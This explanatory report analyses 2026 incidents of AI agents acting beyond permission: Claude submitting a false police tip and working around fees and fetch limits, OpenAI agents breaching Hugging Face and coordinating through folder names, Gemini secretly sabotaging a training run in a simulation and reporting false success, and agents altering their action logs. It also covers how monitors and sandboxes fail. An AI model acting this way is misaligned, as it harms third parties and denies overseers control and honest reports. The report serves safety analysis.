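On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases, which its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* groups into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

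Most of these cases are what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A demand for a fee clearly means that access without paying is not allowed, so an agent that gets around it has good reason to know it is exceeding its permissions. The cases are useful evidence because the behaviour occurred without a hacking exercise or a crowd of other agents. However, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and much of the detail, so outsiders cannot easily judge how clear each restriction was.

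The case that drew the most attention does not fit this pattern well. On 18 July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there suggesting it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

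Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report the tip. The police first heard of it on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger at the tip and the delay. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

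No obstacle had blocked Claude's task in this case. Anthropic had given it very wide freedom to act on random live pages, so the assignment was partly at fault. But no reasonable reading of "example task" includes a false statement to the police about a murder, and the page's purpose was obvious. In another case, Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

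Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### Whether an agent needs a goal of its own

The simpler explanation for these incidents is that the agents were trying to finish their tasks, rather than seeking something for themselves, such as freedom or power. Credentials, internet access and extra computing power are useful for almost any task, so an agent can seek them without valuing them for their own sake.

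Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its four break-ins had goals beyond the assigned exercises, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but its findings fit the behaviour of the internal research model, which readily gave up an impossible task once it had a working way to do so. A model that wanted access to other people's systems for its own sake would have had no reason to give up.

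An agent pursuing an ordinary task can also do something that looks spiteful. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to press him into reversing the decision. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a real-world warning sign. The goal of getting the code accepted is enough to explain the attack, though a person who did the same might be acting from wounded pride.

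The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain as agents trying to finish their tasks. Agents that already had their flags kept working to satisfy a scorer they had imagined, so they seem to have cared about the score more than the task. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks altogether and gathered access and information for the group, knowing that they risked failing those tasks. METR found a general inclination to help "peers".

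The agents' help may have been less altruistic than it looks. Recruiters approached agents that had little budget left, and many agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag, so they had little to lose by helping the group. The group's projects also began as attempts to pass ExploitGym. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% had altered some entries, mostly in obvious small tests. When agents explained why, they said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, never the people at OpenAI.

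So the incident offers little evidence that the agents began with a settled aim. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's ordinary harness and system prompt, which is more typical of a habit that depends on the situation. But OpenAI had not asked for a score or for the success of a group of strangers, so "task pursuit" explains the agents' behaviour only if the task includes goals they picked up along the way.

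The Decoder reported after the attack that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst, including how training produced those motives. Until someone does this for the Hugging Face agents, most of the evidence about their motives is what the agents themselves wrote.

### Evidence for other motives

Simulations by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations provide the best evidence that agents sometimes work against a task instead of going too far to complete it. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company. Its team planned a training run to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Messages in the simulated workplace showed that the agent had objected on welfare grounds, and that its manager had overruled it and then restricted its right to post.

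The agent reasoned that if it cancelled the run, people would notice and restart it, so it should "intervene subtly". It changed the run so that the procedure had no effect, then reported that everything had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the manager asked about it directly, and later wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection". The agent made sure that its assigned task failed, so it was not doing this to finish the task.

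Gemini intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200. But open intervention was common across companies. Claude Opus 4.6 placed holds or changed files in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in seven, and both told the team.

Another simulation put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a company founder who was misleading investors. In one run it helped send a false notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and passed the facts to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but later, while he was away, it warned the investors. The agent acted against its user's instructions and for a purpose it had chosen itself, though many people would sympathise with it.

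Researchers built these scenarios to produce such behaviour. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched deliberately for failures and refined the sabotage scenario against a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results cannot rank models or show how often this happens in real use. The scenario also supplied the motive, because Gemini read that it had already objected rather than reaching that objection during the run. It may have been continuing the role it was given.

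Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to show that suspicion of a test caused the sabotage, and a model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

These objections seriously weaken any estimate of how often this happens, but they do less to weaken the finding that a model can do it at all. The other models read the same planted history, and nearly all of them complied, refused or intervened openly, so the history alone does not explain why Gemini hid what it did. Whether its motive was a "goal of its own" depends partly on how that phrase is defined, since a concern for the welfare of AI systems presumably came from its training, just as a habit of chasing scores does.

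An agent that breaks rules because it is stuck may stop doing so if its operator gives it an accepted way to give up. That remedy may not have worked for Gemini, which could have refused the work openly but had reasoned that open resistance would fail.

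## How a rogue agent differs from an external attack

An external attacker sets out to steal or damage something and has to find a way in. A rogue agent usually starts inside, with a legitimate task and access that its operator gave it. A compromised agent falls between the two, because an outsider supplies the harmful intention but the agent does the damage using its own authority, as in Hardy's confused deputy.

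| | External attack | Compromised agent | Rogue agent with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm? | The attacker | The attacker, but not the operator | Usually nobody |
| Where does the access come from? | A break-in or stolen credentials | The operator, who gave it to the agent for other work | The operator, though the agent may go on to take more |
| Does the behaviour adapt to defences? | Yes | The attacker can adapt, and so can the agent | Only if the agent keeps trying after a refusal |
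| What do the logs show? | Unfamiliar activity, or valid logins used oddly | Valid logins, and perhaps the planted text | Valid logins, and perhaps the agent's written reasoning |
| What is the remedy? | Close the hole, replace credentials, pursue the attacker | The same, and remove whatever the attacker planted | Correct the agent, its task or its permissions |

The same agent can be an insider on one organisation's systems and an outsider on another's. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were insiders at OpenAI, where staff had started them and given them tools. At Hugging Face they were outsiders with stolen credentials.

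Agents differ most from older software in the third row. A faulty program that floods a server with requests will not look for another route when the server blocks it, but an agent may. In early July, after agents crashed the internal service that held their message board, OpenAI withdrew the login they shared and restricted the requests they could make. By 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages in folder names instead, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

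### Older ways of classifying faults

Engineers classified failures by motive long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) calls a fault malicious if a person introduced it to do harm, and non-malicious otherwise. It separately classifies faults by whether they were deliberate. An engineer who knowingly leaves out a safety check to make a system faster has introduced a deliberate but non-malicious fault.

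This scheme works well for what people do to agents. A forged note in an agent's memory is malicious and deliberate. The technician at Knight Capital who missed a server did so without malice or intent. OpenAI's decision to switch off safeguards to measure how well its models could hack was deliberate and not malicious. But the scheme has no obvious place for the agents' own decisions. Under it, only people can introduce malicious faults, so the break-in at Hugging Face counts as non-malicious, even though the agents chose the target and some wrote that they had no permission.

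Like agents, employees start with legitimate access. Security teams divide insider threats into malicious staff, careless staff, and staff whose accounts or computers an outsider has compromised. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database on a guess resembles a careless employee, and an agent that follows planted instructions resembles a compromised one. The closest example of a malicious insider is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which secretly sabotaged its team's work in a simulation.

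An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is harder to classify. It knows the rule, so "careless" is too mild, but it has no malice toward its operator. The closest human equivalent is probably an employee who shares a password to meet a deadline. An employer can threaten that employee with dismissal, but there is little reason to expect the same threat to work on an agent.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals surrounding a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them may tell different colleagues different things. A traitor stands for any component that behaves arbitrarily, whatever its motive, so the term covers a broken sensor that gives two computers different readings as well as a saboteur.

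Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose one lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant says the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander gave conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, because the messages are the same in both cases. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with ordinary unsigned messages, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Four can cope with one traitor and seven with two.

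Byzantine fault tolerance appeals to designers because they don't have to know why a component fails. But its guarantee holds only while fewer than a third of the components are faulty, and the cause of the faults affects how likely that is. Four computers with independent hardware faults will rarely have two at once, whereas four copies of one model can all misread the same evidence or obey the same planted instructions. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, a proportion too high for the guarantee to hold.

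### Rare mistakes and repeated attempts

Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous by mistake once in 1,000 actions, and an automatic check blocks 99% of those attempts. One action in 100,000 would then be dangerous and get through. An operator whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have such a failure about once every ten days.

The same check protects much less against an attacker, who can make every attempt a dangerous one. The chance that it blocks all of 100 independent attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95%.

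Now suppose the agent goes wrong just as rarely, but tries another way each time the check refuses an action, up to 100 times. One action in 1,000 still starts the trouble, but 63% of these episodes now end with a dangerous action getting through. That is about 63 for every 100,000 ordinary actions instead of one, so the operator has about six failures a day instead of one every ten days. The check performs as badly as it would against an attacker, even though nobody intends any harm and the agent is no more likely to make the original mistake.

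Real attempts aren't independent, because a check that blocks a command will usually block it again. An agent that merely repeats itself therefore gains little, but one that learns from each refusal could do better than calculated. On 9 July, for example, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them.

The attack on Hugging Face showed the same persistence. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, but together they gradually produced a way in. Hugging Face concluded that agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones much faster.

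An operator could recover most of the lost protection by counting blocked attempts. If the harness ended the run after three, only about 3% of the episodes would get through. But the count would have to cover every agent working on the same task. With a separate limit of three for each agent, the 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack would have had about 2,100 attempts in total.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI connected the two incidents

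One objection to this distinction is that the victim can't see any difference. Hugging Face had to deal with stolen credentials and intruders on its servers, just as it would have if a criminal gang had attacked it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company found and investigated the intrusion. The company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

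The company worked out that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, but not who was running the system. It referred to "the attacker", reported the incident to the police, and suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safety rules somebody had bypassed or an open one without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because OpenAI was running its own models.

The logs contained a hint that this was an unusual attacker. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, told Forlini that the agent sent every destructive command to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. Carreira took this as a sign that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a spy trying to stay unnoticed might do the same, so this is weak evidence that nobody meant harm.

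OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Hugging Face therefore already had evidence linking the intrusion to OpenAI, but apparently neither company realised this until they shared their findings. OpenAI went public the next day.

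Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to trace an agent. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. The authority then asks the companies that host models to search their logs for that string within a narrow period. In the researchers' experiments, this worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide.

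A malicious operator could filter out odd strings, so in that case the method uses signals carried by the meaning of the text, which the agent needs for its task. The method can't trace a model that runs entirely on the operator's own machines. It would have worked on OpenAI's agents only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not detected Claude's intrusions, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish note in their legal briefing *AI Gone Rogue* (2026).

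### What the cause changes

The objection is right about the first few days, when Hugging Face had to close the hole, replace its credentials and rebuild its servers whoever was responsible. But it could not stop the attack at its source. OpenAI was still running ExploitGym on 19 July and, unlike a criminal gang, was willing to end the test once it understood what was happening. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage.

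The lasting fix also depends on the cause. OpenAI has to change how it trains and tests its models, or the next one may attack someone else through a different vulnerability. If an outsider had hijacked the agents with planted text, new training might have made the next hijacking harder, but the text would have remained and the outsider could have tried again.

The cause of an incident also affects who needs to be told. While Hugging Face thought the intruder was a criminal, it told the police and its users. Once OpenAI knew the agents were its own, it could warn people Hugging Face did not know about. In a July update to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services as part of the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

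But OpenAI was largely free to decide whether to tell anyone about the attack. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that no existing policy on the risks of frontier models would have required the companies to alert the public or even a government body. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack. This gap is serious because the operator may be the only party that can find out what happened in an accident like this one.

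### Liability when nobody ordered the intrusion

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. The law firm advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (Alston & Bird, 2026) divides cases by what the human intended. If a user tells an agent to hack, the user is guilty, just as with any other hacking tool. If the user gives a vague instruction, guilt depends largely on whether the intrusion was foreseeable, and a company that deliberately avoids finding out how its agents get results may be treated as if it knew. If nobody could reasonably have anticipated the intrusion, criminal intent is very hard to prove.

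OpenAI would presumably want to be in the last group. But Alston & Bird adds that disabled safety controls and ignored warnings could weaken such a defence. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and its on-call staff had let the tests continue after the June alert.

Some commentators attribute the intent to the agents themselves. The legal news site Above the Law argues that the statute concerns purpose rather than malice, and that the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face's systems. A federal appeals court ruling on 4 August 2026 makes this argument difficult. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court lifted the order that had kept Perplexity's shopping agent off Amazon, holding that when a customer sends the agent there, the customer is accessing Amazon's computers. The law firm Shumaker explains that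 the court read the statute as applying to people and legal entities, and considered the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

If an agent is only a tool, it can't be guilty, whatever its purposes, so a court has to find a person or company that intended the access. That was easy in the Amazon case because customers had asked the agent to shop there, but nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to visit Hugging Face. Shumaker notes that the court did not set a general rule for attributing an agent's conduct.

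Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could rely on recklessness instead. One clause of the Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that giving a capable model hacking tasks, with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside, might qualify. They cite the 1991 appeal in which the court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him.

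The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a sandbox. The clause that Cohen and colleagues quote covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says that a company would have to be substantially certain the crime would occur and go ahead anyway.

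Civil claims look more promising because the burden of proof is lower, but intent still causes an odd result. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. Some lawyers favour strict liability, which would make companies pay for whatever damage their agents do. Others prefer negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan favours negligence but would add a malfunction rule, like the one in product liability, for models that behave much like a human wrongdoer.

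The first company whose agent escapes and hacks a stranger has the best defence against a negligence claim. Calo expects later defendants to find it much harder to say that nobody could have foreseen it. Alston & Bird reports that, under a recent California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system generally can't avoid civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. Similarly, Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* explains that an AI system has no legal personality under English law, so liability must fall on a person or company.

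It may still be unclear which company is responsible. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility may be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the "many hands" problem and argue that the European Union's AI Act does not deal with it adequately, because the Act relies on providers to disclose information to the other parties. Responsibility is unusually simple to assign in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI made the models, ran the test and set the task.

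Hugging Face's chief executive said in the summer that the company would not sue OpenAI for the time being, but California did on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The case does not depend on what the agents intended or on anyone at OpenAI having wanted the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

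*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. If true, that may not help OpenAI much, because a widely known problem is easier to foresee.

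## What containment can and cannot prevent

Containment means that an operator limits in advance what an agent can reach or change. Its main advantage is that it does not depend on the cause of a failure. An agent with no access to a company's bank account can't empty the account, whether an attacker has hijacked the agent, an update has broken it or it has misread an invoice.

### The main forms

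An operator can isolate an agent by running it in a sandbox with few or no connections to other systems, which limits what it can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside firms that test the company's unreleased models for hacking ability to allow, by default, no outside connection except to the model itself, and to check this before every test.

Under least privilege, the operator grants an agent only the permissions its task needs, which limits what the agent can do with the systems it reaches. An agent that writes a monthly sales report, for example, needs permission to read the sales database but not to change it. PocketOS's agent could delete live data because a token meant for a minor job gave it full access.

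An approval gate holds a sensitive action until a person or another model agrees to it. Its protection depends on what the reviewer knows and how carefully they look. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who checked automated recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny. In their own study of 695 incidents, the researchers found all 12 of their failure types both where a person took part in each step and where the agent worked largely alone, so keeping a person involved is not a complete safeguard.

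Spending and rate limits cap the total damage without distinguishing good actions from bad ones. If a furniture maker lets its agent pay out at most $5,000 a day and checks the accounts every Friday, the agent can misdirect at most $25,000 in a five-day week before somebody looks. But the limit also blocks legitimate payments, so a genuine invoice for $8,000 has to wait for a person to approve it.

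A blocking monitor checks each proposed action just before it runs and blocks any that look dangerous. Many monitors read the record only afterwards, which helps investigators but prevents nothing during that run. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Why a useful agent can still do harm

A simple argument suggests that none of these limits can make a useful agent completely safe:

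1. A useful agent must change something outside itself.
2. Whatever can carry useful changes can also carry harmful ones.
3. Telling the two apart requires judging purpose and context.
4. Containment can therefore reduce the harm an agent does but cannot exclude it.

A useful agent affects the world even if it only answers questions, because people act on the answers. If an agent copies the wrong account number into a summary and an employee pays that account, the money is gone even though the agent never accessed the bank's systems. An agent would be safe if nobody used its output, but then there would be no reason to run it.

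The claim that useful channels can also carry harm is easier to dispute, because many narrow tasks allow very tight limits. An agent that can only set an office thermostat between 18 and 22 degrees can't do much damage with it. The furniture maker could limit payments in a similar way. It could keep its suppliers' account numbers in a file the agent can't change, and let the agent only match an invoice to an existing order and release the agreed amount once. A forged notice about a supplier's new bank account would then fail, because the agent couldn't enter the new number. The agent would still read untidy paperwork, which ordinary software does badly. Its worst mistake would be to pay a real supplier for a real order too early, or for goods that never arrived.

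This objection holds for tasks like these, because the operator can list every change the agent can make and decide whether each one is tolerable. But a person must now judge whether a supplier has really changed banks before updating the file, and the same forgery might fool them.

The simplest tasks may not need an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive tasks. These include dropping low-value processes, which may carry less risk than giving them to an agent.

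Tight limits are much harder to write for agents with open-ended output, such as those that write code, write emails or run commands. Nobody can list all the useful programs, emails or commands such an agent might need to produce and leave out the harmful ones.

Simple rules can block some harmful changes without anyone having to judge each case. An agent that pays invoices never needs to delete backups, so its operator can forbid that outright. But many of the damaging actions in the 2026 incidents were ordinary ones done in the wrong place. Engineers delete storage volumes and publish software packages every day, and a rule against either would stop a lot of legitimate work.

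Even if all its premises hold, the argument shows only that containment can fail, and the failures could be arbitrarily rare. A monitor might misjudge an action's purpose only once in a million times. Similarly, banks can't rule out theft by cashiers who handle cash, but they can keep the losses small enough to bear.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a related difficulty long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A modern example is a tax program that must read its user's income. The program could harm the customer by working badly or by passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program, and concentrated on preventing leaks, which is known as the confinement problem.

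Lampson considered total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program, "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information and would have to be banned too. He proposed a rule of transitivity instead: if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must also be confined. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and block every route by which it could leak information.

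Lampson sorted these routes into three groups. Some use storage that the program can write to and an outsider can read. Others use legitimate outputs, such as the bill for the service. The third group, covert channels, uses effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the computer. Blocking covert channels completely may require the operating system to slow the program down on purpose. A less drastic option is to accept some leakage and limit how much information can get through.

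OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 did not satisfy the transitivity rule. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI in effect trusted the service, which had flaws it did not know about. Agents in separate tests could write to and read from the same service, so their message board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from "direct or transitive" internet access, apart from a restricted service that supplies cached material for particular tasks.

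Lampson's rules deal only with leaks. A perfectly confined agent could still ruin the files its user gave it to work on, because deleting a database doesn't require sending data anywhere. Lampson set aside the problem of programs that do not perform as advertised, which includes this kind of damage.

### What the undecidability argument proves

Certifying programs also has a mathematical limit. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a machine far more intelligent than any person. It defines containment as stopping the machine whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise letting it act. This requires a checker that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will do harm, and the paper proves that no such checker can exist.

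The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program T and every input I, whether T eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose that a perfect harm checker did exist. Someone could then take any T and I and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this harms nobody.
2. Do something harmful.

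The new program reaches its harmful step if and only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on it would show whether T stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every T and I, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

The proof rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, but it leaves open whether a particular program can be judged correctly. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system.

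Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, so those methods would not work on it. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This answer is less convincing for coding agents, whose job is to write and run programs.

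However, an operator can remove two other conditions the proof needs. One is unlimited running time. If the harness stops every program after an hour, anyone can find out whether a program finishes in time by running it in a sandbox for an hour. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to agents. A language model always finishes computing its next output, but an agent that calls the model in a loop might never stop. A fixed limit on the number of steps guarantees that the agent stops, and a computer could then in principle determine whether its behaviour meets a precisely defined standard.

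In practice, it may still be impossible to find the answer. Checking a system on every possible input of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, would take 2^300 tests. That is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The proof also needs a harmful act that the machine can carry out. In a sandbox with nothing harmful in reach, the new program's last step is impossible, and the operator can be sure of that without knowing anything about T. The operator has to verify only the sandbox, which is one particular program and much simpler than the model inside it. The remaining question is whether an agent can be useful with nothing harmful in reach. The argument from usefulness already raises that question, so the theorem adds little to it.

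A monitor can judge one action at a time without predicting a whole run. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that passes each output to a judging program and substitutes a safe default if the program rejects it, so every output that gets through is acceptable to the program. They recognise that the main difficulty is defining a judging program that captures what people actually want.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to live with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. This gives operators little reason to despair, because an agent that did serious harm once in a trillion tasks would be safer than almost anything else they run.

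A proof about a sandbox also assumes that somebody has set it up correctly, which was not the case in Anthropic's four incidents.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

In December 2025, an AWS engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to fix a bug. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times later reported, citing anonymous sources, that the agent had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". An outage followed that affected a service in mainland China. It lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

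AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such a change. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and "bypassed" this check, a word that may suggest more cunning than the evidence supports. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and the engineer didn't need anyone else's approval. On that account, the check did not apply, so Kiro did not evade it.

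Amazon disputes the story and attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. By its account, the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

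Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, whatever tool the engineer was using. But the agent is still relevant, because an engineer with the same access might well have fixed the bug without deleting anything. In its published statement, Amazon does not say whether Kiro chose the deletion or whether the engineer approved it. According to Engadget, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

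Amazon's remedy was to require peer review for access to live systems, which also suggests that approval was part of the problem. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### Safeguards that did not cover the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic also had safeguards that they did not apply where they turned out to need them.

OpenAI ran the July tests without the filters that stop its customers from using its models to hack. This was reasonable, because the filters would have flagged the test itself. But OpenAI also left out the Codex system prompt that encourages agents to stay within bounds, and auto-review, in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. It is less clear why OpenAI had to omit the prompt, since a reminder to stay inside the test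 would not necessarily have stopped an agent from attacking the test's targets.

OpenAI later reported a preliminary finding that attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt its customers use. The company identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another.

A hundredfold reduction might still be too small for a test with 20,000 agents. If one agent in ten would otherwise have attacked something out of scope, the reduction would make it one in 1,000, which is still about 20 agents. In July, a single agent found working credentials and shared them with all the others. A system prompt also works by making an agent less inclined to leave its limits, whereas isolation is supposed to hold whatever the agent is inclined to do.

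OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI also believes its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic had a similar gap. From April 2026 it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it was already monitoring its internal coding agents. But in August it admitted that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, where it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

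Anthropic later tested which of its safeguards would have caught three of its four incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Would have ended the session | Would have ended the session | Would have ended the session |
| Auto mode, which reviews actions before they run | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% of actions | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
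| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have caught it | Would have caught it, probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The new monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox also caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents and knew what to look for. In the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the incidents, the offline monitor flagged only about 1% of actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning.

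These results show why judging purpose is hard. The hacking filters caught every incident because they block offensive work whatever its purpose, so they would have blocked the legitimate exercise too. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Auto mode had instructions to allow the intended exercise, and it would have let through 93% of the internal model's actions, perhaps because the attack looked much like a normal attempt at the task.

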